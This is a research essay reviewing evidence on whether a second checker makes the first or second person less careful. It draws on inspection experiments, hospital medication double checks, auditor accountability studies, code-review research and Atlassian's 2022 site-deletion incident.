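The researchers had expected people to search less when they worked with the robot, but found no significant difference in search time or in the area uncovered. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

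If this explanation is right, measuring time and area can miss an important kind of loafing. A reviewer could likewise scroll through every changed line at a normal pace without working out what they do.

The evidence for it is fairly weak, though. The difference rests on five defects per person. The researchers report it as significant (p = .029), but their test statistic, Z = −1.83, would give a p value of about .07 in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The groups also got different practice. People working alone had spent three quarters of the session finding defects themselves, while the robot's partners had mostly seen defects with red marks around them. The robot's partners may have become worse at searching, or improved less, without losing motivation.

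In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found no loss of performance when people filled gift bags with cotton balls in a team with a robot. However, participants tended to report less effort with the robot than with a human partner or alone. Filling bags differs from checking work because inattention soon leads to fewer or wrongly filled bags, while an inattentive checker may get the same results as a careful one until there is a defect to find.

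### What makes a checker relax

Checkers are most likely to relax when their partner seems good at the job. Marold (2011) told some participants in a monitoring task that their partner was motivated to do well, and others that their partner might slack off. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) reports that Marold's participants reduced their effort with the motivated partner but worked harder to make up for the one who might slack off. Participants who knew only that they shared the job also reduced their effort, so they seem to have assumed that an unknown partner would do their share.

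People may be influenced more by what they see of a partner's work than by the partner's reputation. Bertović had people search ultrasonic images of a copper component for flaws. Some second inspectors were told that a highly experienced colleague had gone first, but that colleague's results included only 66% of the flaws. Bertović expected them to relax but reports that they performed better. Cymek, summarising the same experiment, reports no difference in the number of flaws found. By either account, the second inspectors did not seem to loaf. In another experiment, Bertović found that first inspectors who expected a second inspection worked as hard as people who expected none.

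Showing the first person's result to the second gives the second person something to rely on and exposes the first person's work to a colleague's judgment. Cymek's first inspectors spent longer on their inspections, which fits this idea, although they did not take significantly longer than people working alone. The form of the result could matter too. In the chemical-plant study, an alert showed only that a product was faulty, so verifying it meant going through all the measurements again. A red mark around a letter takes a moment to confirm, and may lead the second person to look there and skim the rest.

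Cymek's second inspectors relaxed less than those in the chemical plant, though by that reasoning they should have relaxed more. Cymek suspects that workload explains the difference, because the chemical-plant participants had two other tasks to do at the same time. Other research has found that people hand more of a demanding task to an algorithm when they are busy. But the two studies differed in several ways, and nobody has yet tested workload by running the same redundant check with and without competing tasks. Difficulty can also make people loaf less, because they are more likely to think that their own contribution is needed on a hard task.

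Individual feedback has the clearest experimental support, because Manzey and colleagues and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* varied it directly. In both studies, participants would receive the feedback only after the work was over, so the improvement must have come from expecting to be assessed individually rather than from learning about their mistakes.

Code reviewers often work under the conditions that favour loafing. They may be checking a capable colleague's finished work, which has already passed automated checks, while their own work waits. They may never learn which faults they missed. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about the reviewer than about the author, at least if authors behave like first inspectors.

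### Checking a colleague's work and making it

That last condition is the main weakness of the comparison with code review, because both people in these experiments look for faults someone else introduced. An author also wants to finish the change and may be attached to a particular solution, while a laboratory inspector has no stake in whether a circuit board is sound.

In a nonblinded check, the second inspector sees a mark wherever the first inspector found something. The reviewer of a change has no such marks, so how much the reviewer relies on the author depends more on reputation and guesswork.

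Checking medicines in a hospital is closer to code review, because one nurse may prepare a dose and a colleague then check it before the patient receives it. The first nurse can therefore create an error as well as overlook one. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports a study in a children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked identified errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records.

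Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a complete check for more than 93% of these, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", much like a nonblinded check, because one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for instance by reading out the dose they had calculated.

Where policy required double-checking, it had no significant association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check), with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the hospital's required checks could have prevented a fair number of errors or none. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they would have worked better.

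Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, range 0.54 to 0.95). People may pay more attention to a check they asked for because something worried them. But the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

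*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether double-checking reduces errors.

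The largest trial, by Kruse and colleagues (1992), covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients in Australia. Wards switched between single and double checks, with one ward double-checking throughout. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks to 2.12 with double checks, so double-checking about 1,160 doses prevented one recorded error. These checks would take about 124 hours at the speed of the nurses in the children's hospital. The actual time per prevented error is probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that Kruse and colleagues doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

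Modic and colleagues' (2016) trial of 5,238 insulin injections also seemed to favour double checks at first, but the advantage was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. The comparison was also unfair because nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group. People are likely to report fewer errors than a search of the records would find.

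Douglass and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem by planting errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. In the simulation, 91% of the single-check group and 67% of the double-check group missed a wrong dose, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a wrong drug, the figures were 46% and zero. However, the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy. Koyama and colleagues note that some junior nurses in the simulation deferred to senior ones. A junior engineer who reviews a senior colleague's change may defer in the same way.

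Nurses can also carry out most of a check but skip the difficult step of calculating the dose. In one children's hospital in the review, observers watched 2,000 doses and found that nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a later review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip checks.

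Two people can overlook an error even when they check the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that contained the error but did not notice it.

None of these hospital studies measured how carefully the first nurse prepared a dose when expecting a second check. They mostly counted the errors that remained at the end, which depend on both nurses' care.

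## Whether authors take less care when a reviewer follows

First inspectors in the laboratory did not take less care because a second inspector followed, but they were checking other people's work. An author is producing the work and may be less careful when someone else will check it. Software testers were warning about this by 2000.

### The test team that made the software worse

*Better Testing, Worse Quality?* (Hendrickson, 2000) tells the story of Chuck, the test manager at a small software company. Chuck has quadrupled the test team, trained it and given it better methods, and his testers found more bugs in the latest release than in the previous two combined. Yet customers are complaining more than before, and Susan, the vice president he reports to, wants to know why.

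Chuck concludes that the developers began to test less when the test team grew. They had done a lot of their own testing before he arrived, but now they expected the testers to "find all the bugs". More bugs therefore reached the testers, who caught many but not all of them, so more bugs also reached customers. A manager who responds to the complaints by hiring more testers will make the developers test even less. Hendrickson compares this to turning a thermostat the wrong way in a cold room, then turning it further because the room is still cold.

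Chuck's two facts are compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the developers used to send 100 bugs to a team that caught 40 of them, so 60 reached customers. If the improved team catches 60%, customers are worse off only when the developers send more than 150. The testers would then find more than 90, over twice as many as before. Hendrickson advises managers to investigate any rise in the number of bugs found, because the testers may be improving, the code may be getting worse, or both.

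Deadline pressure, as well as complacency, can lead a team to hand over unfinished work. Susan remembers overhearing a developer who wanted more time to get her code right, and whose team lead replied that they were already late and should "just get it into test". The developer still cared about her code, but having a test team meant her lead could pass it on unfinished. Some work may also be done by neither group, as when a developer doesn't build the tools to test her own component because she thinks that is the test department's job, but the department isn't set up to do it.

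To remedy this, Chuck splits his team into smaller specialised groups, so that the developers seem to have fewer testers, and refuses requests for more testers. He tells a development lead that bad software takes longer to get through testing. As the queue grows, the lead orders his staff to test every component thoroughly before handing it over, and far fewer bugs reach the testers.

Hendrickson wrote the story as an illustration, and it contains no measurements. In over a dozen years in the industry, she had seen several examples of better testing leading to worse quality. The story explains how such a loop could work, but doesn't show how common or strong it is.

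### Measurements in software companies

Searches turn up no study that measured developers' own testing before and after a company added or removed a test team, a review rule or automated checks while everything else stayed the same. The studies they do turn up provide weaker evidence.

Yahoo ran something like Hendrickson's loop in reverse. In *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*, Perry (2015) reports that the company removed its quality assurance team, mostly between mid-2014 and early 2015. Two Yahoo executives said that errors fell and development became much faster. According to Perry, engineers' code now went live without another team checking it, and a fault could shut down systems and affect customers directly. One of the executives, Jay Rossiter, said this changed how engineers thought about problems.

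However, Yahoo also switched from releasing code in batches to continuous release, which could have reduced errors by itself. The evidence comes from executives describing their own programme. According to CIOReview, companies that kept their test departments object that a company without one finds fewer defects, but the defects may still be there.

Figures from Steve McConnell's book *Code Complete* come closer to measuring the effect of review itself. They cover 11 programs written by the same group of people. The five written without reviews averaged 4.50 errors per 100 lines, and the six written with reviews averaged 0.82. *Collaborative programming*, a set of University of Washington course slides, quotes these figures. The slides also state that the "prospect of a review raises your quality threshold", but offer no evidence for that claim.

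How much of that improvement came from the authors depends on how much the reviewers caught. The slides put the average detection rate at 55% for inspections of a program's design and 60% for inspections of its code. If the six programs had only code inspections, reviewers of average skill would have brought the errors down to 1.80, so the authors must have more than halved their own mistakes to reach 0.82. If the programs had both kinds of inspection, the reviewers alone would have brought the errors down to

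4.50 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.81.

The figures therefore fit authors who became much more careful or did not change at all. They would fit authors who became much more careless only if the reviewers were unusually good or the reviewed programs were easier. With only 11 programs, a difference in difficulty is a real possibility.

Developers also skip tests for reasons unrelated to whether someone will check their work. *Testability First!* (2019) reports interviews with managers and developers who worked on 15 particularly error-prone components. The developers agreed that tests were valuable but put new features first, and they tended to give up on components that were hard to test. One team had lost many of its people and had started work before the requirements were clear. Testers checked the software by hand before release, so the developers may have relied on them, but the other pressures could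 explain the missing tests on their own.

In *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023), 34% of respondents wanted to test less than they did. Many disliked testing colleagues' code that was badly written or hard to understand, but had nothing against testing in general. Three respondents mentioned a dedicated tester or quality assurance department. One worked at a company with more people in quality assurance than in development, and said that managers valued the time spent on testing as a result. A large test team could encourage developers to test, unlike what happened at Chuck's company.

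### Auditors who expect a review

In accounting firms, a junior auditor examines part of a client's accounts and writes up the work, and a supervisor reviews it. The junior auditor is in much the same position as the author of a change. Researchers can study this process experimentally by deciding at random who expects a review and what they know about the reviewer.

*The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016) reports, citing Tan (1995) among others, that having to answer to a reviewer increases auditors' effort and improves their performance. It also cites *Justification of Decisions in Auditing* (Koonce, Anderson and Marchant, 1995), which found that auditors expecting a review gave more justifications for their decisions. Auditors in that study also wrote more justifications when the evidence was inconsistent or missing than when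 it was corroborating. But more justification doesn't always mean better work, and the 2016 paper also describes experiments in which accountable auditors read too much into irrelevant information.

Extra effort helps only people who know enough to use it. *Accountability effects on auditors' performance* (Tan and Kao, 1999) found that accountability made no difference on easy tasks. On moderately difficult tasks it helped auditors with a lot of relevant knowledge, and on the hardest tasks it helped only those who also had strong problem-solving ability. An author who doesn't know how the shop's vouchers work may test for longer and still miss the voucher fault.

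The form of the review matters too. In an experiment by Brazel and colleagues (2004), auditors who expected a face-to-face review spent more time on their work and produced better working papers than auditors who expected an electronic one. Both groups expected a review, so the experiment doesn't show how either form compares with no review. But a pull request is much closer to an electronic review, so authors may feel less pressure from it than the audit findings as a whole suggest.

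Auditors also adapt their work to what they know about the reviewer. Duh, Chang and Chen (2007) tested this in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* with 136 auditors at a large accounting firm in Taiwan, who averaged less than two years' experience. Some assessed why a computer-chip maker's profit margin had risen sharply, which the client attributed to a different product mix and better production technology. Others checked the client's purchasing controls and learned that 2 of 32 purchase orders showed a different unit price from the invoice. The client said the supplier had raised its price after the orders went out.

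For each task, the researchers divided the auditors at random into five groups. One group expected no review. The other four read that their manager would review their judgment, that the result would affect their pay and promotion, and that they would have to explain their reasoning at a meeting a week later. One of these four learned nothing about the manager's views. The other three learned, respectively, that the manager trusted the client, wanted an objective assessment, and distrusted the client. All the auditors rated from 0 to 100 how likely the client's explanation was to account for the discrepancy. They gave one rating before they learned the manager's attitude and another after they had read the case.

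| Manager's attitude to the client | Profit margin: first and final rating | Change | Purchasing controls: first and final rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 62.5, then 70.0 | +7.5 | 72.0, then 65.3 | −6.7 |
| Objective | 67.3, then 64.6 | −2.7 | 70.6, then 62.5 | −8.1 |
| Distrustful | 73.1, then 64.6 | −8.5 | 68.0, then 59.3 | −8.7 |

Auditors moved towards the manager's view in the profit-margin task, and the changes differed significantly between groups in that task (p = .027) but not in the purchasing task (p = .924). Duh, Chang and Chen had predicted this contrast because checks on controls follow clear guidelines, which leave little room to favour anyone's opinion.

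The result is tentative, because the final ratings in the profit-margin task did not differ significantly (p = .372). The trusting and distrustful managers' groups did differ once the researchers adjusted for initial ratings (p = .037), but they had only 12 and 13 members. The trusting manager's group happened to start lowest and the distrustful manager's group highest, and chance differences like these tend to shrink on a second rating anyway. The trusting manager had asked for the work on time and expected an explanation for excessive hours, so haste may explain some of the auditors' apparent trust. We also cannot tell from the experiment whether expecting a review improves judgment, because Duh, Chang and Chen do not report the ratings of the auditors who expected none.

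Duh, Chang and Chen describe an experiment by Turner (2001) in which auditors whose reviewer trusted the client examined fewer pieces of evidence and mostly followed up the client's own explanation. Auditors who did not know the reviewer's views generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical. Tan and Shankar (2010) found that subordinates got better performance ratings when their work matched the reviewer's opinion.

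In an experiment with 78 auditors, Duh, Lin and Liao varied the supervisor's attitude and whether the review would take place in person or by e-mail. Auditors leaned towards the supervisor's view under both review formats. Among those who expected to meet in person, auditors with a sceptical supervisor also looked for more evidence against the client's explanation, and less in its favour, than auditors with a trusting one. This difference was smaller among those who expected a review by e-mail.

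They interpret the results with a distinction that Lerner and Tetlock discuss in their 1999 review. People under *process accountability* have to justify how they reached a decision, while people under *outcome accountability* have to justify the result. Psychological studies suggest that process accountability improves judgment more, though Lerner and Tetlock warn that the improvement may not appear when, for instance, people know what the reviewer wants to hear. A code reviewer who asks how the author tested a discount imposes process accountability. A reviewer who only wants to see that the automated checks passed imposes something closer to outcome accountability, and gives the author little reason to try a case that the checks leave out.

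### What programmers report

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, asked 16 software engineers why they felt answerable for the quality of their code. The main reasons were their own standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. Alami and colleagues found that these motives act mainly while people write code, before a review starts.

Among engineers' reasons for taking care, only reputation clearly depends on other people seeing the code. One engineer wanted to be safely outside the bottom 20% of developers in case the company ever cut that share. Another said that nobody would ask whether the code was clean, but kept it clean so that later developers could understand it. A reviewer should make little difference to how careful the second engineer is. Engineers may not take this kind of pride in code that an AI agent wrote and that they submitted without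 testing.

Alami and colleagues then had 23 programmers act out code reviews in four online groups, for example with junior developers reviewing a senior colleague's code. They report that accountability shifted from individual to shared once the review began. One participant said that after approving a change he was "also on the line", along with the author.

Shared accountability could be good or bad for the author's care. The author has as much reason to test as before if the reviewer's responsibility is added to the author's, but less if the two divide a fixed amount between them, which is diffusion of responsibility. The study can't show which of these happens because it relies on what people said. One of the researchers had written the code for the acted reviews, so nobody could observe how carefully an author works when expecting a review.

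In the second half of each session, participants discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had written earlier. Several thought they would feel less accountable without a human reviewer, since they had no reputation to protect in front of a machine. Another expected to be "the only person responsible", because nobody can blame a language model. The first reaction implies that human review makes authors more careful, but the second leaves open the possibility that it makes them less careful by giving them someone to share the blame with.

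SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, is much more confident. It calls the extra care people take when they have an audience the "Ego Effect". Its *Best Practices for Code Review* says a study at Cisco Systems "found" that spot-checking 20% to 33% of the code lowered defect density. But an older SmartBear white paper, *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, explains that the study's rules required a review of every change, which means the study could not have tested spot checks. The older paper says only that reviewing 20% to 33% of the code will "probably" give the most benefit for the time spent. SmartBear also guesses there that a one-in-three chance of review is enough to keep people careful and that one in ten may not be.

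The Cisco study, which covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months, contains one observation about authors' care. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had written notes to guide the reviewer, and those reviews turned up hardly any defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's account of the study, considers two explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes may have lulled reviewers into checking only what the notes mentioned.

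SmartBear examined 300 annotated reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. That is reasonable evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but weaker evidence that few defects remained, since the study counted only the defects they found. Authors who volunteer notes may also be more careful in general. If SmartBear is right, a team could get some of the benefit of accountability by asking every author to explain the change in writing.

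### Protection without an audience

Outside software, researchers have often tested risk compensation on cyclists who wear helmets. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about medication that prevents HIV infection, describes the underlying theory that people accept a certain level of perceived risk in return for the benefits of an activity. A cyclist who feels safer in a helmet might therefore ride faster until the risk feels the same as before.

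*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a systematic review of meta-analyses, found no clear sign of risk compensation. In one of the analyses it covers, Olivier and Creighton adjusted their estimates for possible risk compensation and got nearly the same result. According to the review, the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, although it is unclear whether such changes help or harm. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may ride more safely in general, which could hide some compensation.

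Individual studies disagree. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* summarises one that found no effect of helmets on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. Motorcyclists who wore helmets tended to compensate by speeding. Results for car safety equipment are also mixed, and include the partial offsetting that Crandall and Graham found.

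The most striking experiment in favour of risk compensation fits the theory poorly. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests than those in caps. But they thought of the helmet only as a mount for the eye tracker, and it could not have protected them from anything in the tests. They are therefore very unlikely to have taken more risks because they believed the helmet protected them.

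Researchers have also studied whether a cyclist's helmet changes how much care other people take. Walker argued in 2007 that drivers behave differently around a cyclist who wears one. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data, which came from a single cyclist, Walker himself, and concluded there is "little to no evidence" for risk compensation in helmet wearing.

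These studies suggest that protection alone seldom makes people careless enough to cancel its benefit. Authors may relax even less than cyclists wearing helmets, because the reviewer who protects them also examines their work. But a careless author risks less personal harm than a careless cyclist, because customers suffer much of the damage from a faulty change.

### When an author should slacken

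The audit experiments suggest that accountability to a reviewer makes people take more care, while the evidence that authors take less care is mostly anecdote and analogy. But the auditors signed their work, and those in Duh, Chang and Chen's experiment believed their pay depended on it. Software authors may have much less at stake in a review.

A simple calculation shows why **who bears the cost of a fault** matters so much. Let *B* be what a fault costs the author if the reviewer finds it, in embarrassment and rework, and let *L* be what it costs the author if it reaches production. Without a reviewer, every fault costs the author *L*. With a reviewer who catches a share *c* of faults, a fault costs the author on average

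*cB* + (1 − *c*)*L*.

This is more than *L* only if *B* is greater than *L*. Review therefore gives authors more reason to test when a colleague finding the fault would hurt them more than the fault reaching production. A better reviewer makes review's effect on this incentive larger but cannot change its direction.

Suppose an author has to get up at night to repair production faults, and considers each one as bad as 180 minutes of work. Dealing with a reviewer's comment takes 20 minutes. If the reviewer catches 60% of faults, the average burden of a fault falls from 180 minutes to 84, and the author has less than half as much reason to test. If a separate team repairs production faults instead, so that each one takes only 10 minutes of the author's time, the same reviewer raises the average burden from 10 minutes to 16, and the author has more reason to test.

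Chuck and Yahoo changed different parts of this calculation. By letting the queue grow, Chuck made sending him faulty code worse for developers. Yahoo removed the checkers, so engineers could no longer count on anyone to catch a fault before it reached customers. If an approval also shifts blame from the author to the reviewer, review lowers *L* and gives the author another reason to take less care.

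An author whose name is on a change can lose face in the review and again when the change fails, while an anonymous author loses little in either case. But naming people can backfire if managers use defect counts to decide pay. SmartBear warns that developers will then turn against the process and focus on improving their numbers rather than their code.

A reviewer whose views the author doesn't know should get more careful work, which is consistent with the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues. Once the author knows the reviewer's habits, *B* is close to zero for any fault that the reviewer tends to overlook. One engineer told Alami and colleagues that senior reviewers sometimes passed code that broke a rule, provided it was readable and had no silly mistakes. Authors who work with the same reviewer for years have time to learn these habits.

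Deadline pressure encourages authors to take less care, because testing takes time now and a fault causes trouble later. The lead in Hendrickson's story could meet a deadline by handing unfinished work to the test team, which would have been harder if there had been no such team. But authors without a reviewer also test less when they are late, so review explains only the extra tests that authors skip because someone else will look at the change.

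## What reviewers assume the author has already done

A Google reviewer who approves a change vouches that it does what it is supposed to do. To know this directly, the reviewer of the free-delivery change would have to run the program with a voucher, or at least check that one of the author's tests does. A reviewer who only reads the changed lines has to trust the author about the rest. This trust is easier to study than an author's care, because reviewers leave written comments and researchers can easily plant faults for them to find.

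### Whether reviewers read the tests

Authors often submit automated tests with a change. These are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A passing test shows only that the code handles the cases in the test. If the only test for the free-delivery change had used a 60-euro order and no voucher, it would have passed, and the reviewer would have had to read the test to notice which cases were missing.

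*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) compared how often reviewers commented on test files and on production files, which contain the code that users run. It covered more than 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on nearly 69,000 pull requests from six other projects.

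| | Test files with a comment | Production files with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Spadini and colleagues, both kinds in one change | 29% | 43% |
| Spadini and colleagues, only one kind in the change | 48% | 44% |
| Sun and colleagues, both kinds in one change | 27% | 36% |
| Sun and colleagues, only one kind in the change | 38% | 39% |

Reviewers commented less on tests when the same change included production code. When a change contained only tests, they commented on them about as often as on production code. They seem willing to review tests but give them lower priority. Spadini and colleagues found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files. Whether a file was a test was the least useful of the nine factors they used to predict defects.

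Comments measure attention imperfectly, since a reviewer may read a good test and have nothing to add. Both studies also left out reviews without comments, so the percentages would be lower if they covered all changes.

Spadini and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, and five said they sometimes don't look at the test files because it is enough for them that the files exist. One explained that "you trust the developer who wrote it", and wondered whether reviewers trust too much. Another complained that authors usually test what they have implemented, when they should test what they were supposed to implement. An author who never thought of vouchers will not write a test for them, so the presence of a test file is weak evidence that the change handles vouchers correctly.

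The interviewees said that when they do read tests, they mainly want to know whether the tests cover every path through the code, especially the unusual cases. Reviewers in the three projects seldom raised this in writing. In a sample of 600 comments on test files, about 5% were suggestions about tested or untested paths, and some of the 9% that pointed out defects concerned missing tests. One interviewee's reason for caring less about tests was that a manager will call about a bug in production but not about one in a test.

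Only two of the 12 interviewees described copying a change to their own computer to examine it, and one of them usually ran the new feature and its tests. This is practical only if the program is small enough to set up easily. Twelve interviews are too few to show how many reviewers run the code, but the practice seems to depend on the reviewer's initiative.

Meta gives its reviewers more information about what the author has checked. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* explains that authors there fill in a test plan listing the steps they took to check the change, and the reviewer can repeat those steps. A reviewer who reads that the author tried one order, without a voucher, can ask about vouchers. But a reviewer who is satisfied by seeing a test file, without reading it, may treat a test plan the same way.

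Automated checks could encourage the same kind of trust. GitHub Actions, introduced in 2019, can run a project's tests on every pull request and show the reviewer whether they passed. Sun and colleagues compared reviews from before and after projects adopted it. In two projects, Pandas and Spark, the share of test files that reviewers commented on dropped right after adoption, and in Spark it kept falling. In three others, reviewers had commented on so few test files before adoption that there was little room for a decline.

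Across all six projects, however, attention did not shift significantly from tests to production code (p = .537). The shift became significant (p = .007) when Sun and colleagues left out VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 comments concerned tests. They had some reason to treat VSCode as a special case, but a result that depends on dropping one of the six projects is fragile. The decline in Pandas and Spark might also be partly sensible, if reviewers had stopped pointing out problems that the service now reported.

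### Inputs that someone else should have checked

Reviewers can also assume that new code will receive only valid data. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two short programs, each with its tests and three planted faults. One program failed if it received an empty value where it expected a number, and only two of the 17 developers who reviewed it without a hint found that fault. Those who missed it said, among other things, that they did not usually check for empty values and assumed the input would be valid.

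The same program also returned a wrong result in one unusual case. Most developers found this fault, but some who missed it said they had assumed the tests covered all such cases.

This is close to a direct admission that reviewers rely on the author's testing. It is weak evidence, though, because the developers gave their reasons after learning which faults they had missed, and "I thought the tests covered it" spares them some blame. The researchers also couldn't determine whether the tests made anyone less careful, because every developer received them.

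Unchecked input is also a security problem, because an attacker can send harmful data. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) examined this weakness with 146 participants. *Less is More* (2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find vulnerabilities. Reviewers found more when told to focus on security, but adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that reviewers find more problems with a checklist than without one.

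If a simple instruction helps, reviewers must be able to recognise some of the vulnerabilities they normally miss. They may miss them because they consider security someone else's job, or because they don't think of it. Either way, an author who takes approval to mean that the change is secure may be relying on a check the reviewer never made.

### A deletion script at Atlassian

In April 2022 the software company Atlassian accidentally deleted the sites of 775 customers. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products and their data. Atlassian's post-incident review (2022) describes what the company's engineers had checked beforehand.

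Atlassian had built the functions of a separate app, Insight, into one of its main products, and wanted to delete the old app from its customers' sites. One team requested the deletion and another carried it out with an existing script. The requesting team should have supplied the ID of each copy of the app, but it supplied the IDs of entire sites. The deletion system accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever the ID referred to, without a warning.

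The script had gone through Atlassian's standard peer review, which "focused on which endpoint was being called and how". Reviewers checked that the script sent the right request to the right part of the system. They did not check whether the IDs belonged to apps or to sites, so they missed that the script would send the right request with the wrong kind of ID.

Two more checks failed to catch the mistake. Engineers tried the script in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, but the IDs did not exist there, so the test could not show what they referred to. Then they ran the script on 30 real sites, and it deleted only the app, as intended, because the team had collected the correct IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding. The successful run was good evidence that the script worked, but it did not show whether the IDs on the next list were correct.

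The next run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring did not detect the deletions, because the script used a standard procedure for deleting sites. The first customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still running, but engineers did not confirm the connection until 08:53. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

Atlassian describes what the review covered but not what the reviewers were thinking, so its account doesn't show whether the two teams relied on each other. The team that requested the deletion could have expected the engineers running the script to notice a wrong ID, and those engineers could have expected the first team to know what it wanted to delete. The reviewers may have trusted the list, or it may never have occurred to them that the list needed checking.

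A more careful review of the same kind would not have helped. In the escaped-fault model, a reviewer's miss rate is 100% for any fault outside what they look at, however long they spend on the rest. Looking up a single ID from the list would probably have stopped the deletion.

The list may not have been the only problem. In iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, said that the script had also run in the wrong mode. The script could either mark sites for deletion, which would have made them easier to recover, or delete them permanently. The later post-incident review does not mention the mode. If the setting was already in the script when colleagues approved it, they overlooked something they were supposed to check. If an engineer chose it when starting the script, the colleagues could not have seen it.

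Atlassian's main remedy was to make deletions reversible for a period. It also decided to test every new kind of deletion on its own sites first, and to standardise or automate the review of deletions. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete data. Most of these measures limit the damage even if a reviewer again fails to check the list.

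### Taking over a colleague's judgement

A reviewer can also look at the right thing and still lean towards a colleague's conclusion. Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* describes an experiment by Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman with 119 audit managers and senior managers, who averaged more than nine years' experience and came from two of the Big Four accounting firms.

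The managers reviewed a colleague's work on the accounts of an electronics manufacturer. A competitor had developed a product that might be better and would cost about 20% less, so the manufacturer's inventory may have been worth less than its accounts stated. The managers had to decide how much of the inventory's value to write off. Half of them learned that the colleague had recommended writing off nothing, and the other half learned that the recommendation was $1.2 million.

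Some managers also learned how the colleague felt about the client's controller, who is in charge of the accounts. The colleague who recommended nothing had worked with the controller before and liked him. The one who recommended $1.2 million had found him arrogant and extremely unpleasant.

| Colleague's recommendation | Average write-off by managers who did not know the colleague's feelings | Average write-off by managers who knew them |
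|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

The colleague's recommendation did not significantly influence managers who knew nothing about these feelings. Their two averages were only about $64,000 apart, although the recommendations differed by $1.2 million. Managers who did know had a reason to discount the recommendation, but it influenced them more. Their averages were about $315,000 apart, nearly five times as far as the first group's.

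Frank and Hoffman doubt that the managers were naive about bias, because 38 of 40 experienced auditors in a separate survey thought such feelings could distort a colleague's judgement. They suggest that trying to disregard something keeps it in mind, which psychologists call the ironic rebound effect. The managers may also have shared some of the colleague's liking or dislike.

The experiment doesn't support the claim that reviewers adopt whatever conclusion they are given. The managers who knew only the recommendation largely decided for themselves, and even those who knew about the dislike wrote off less than a third of the $1.2 million. For code review, the result may mean that knowing about an author's bias is not enough to correct for it. A reviewer who knows the author is fed up with a change and wants it finished may still be too ready to agree that it is finished.

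Earlier comments on a change could also distort a review by drawing attention to one kind of fault and away from others. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli designed their experiment mainly to test this. Each program contained three faults, two of them of the same kind. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of those two. The researchers then recorded which developers found the other two faults.

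| Fault that the comment pointed out | Fault still to find | Found by developers who saw the comment | Found by developers who saw no comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty value | Another of the same kind | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Empty value | A different kind | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Unusual case | Another of the same kind | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
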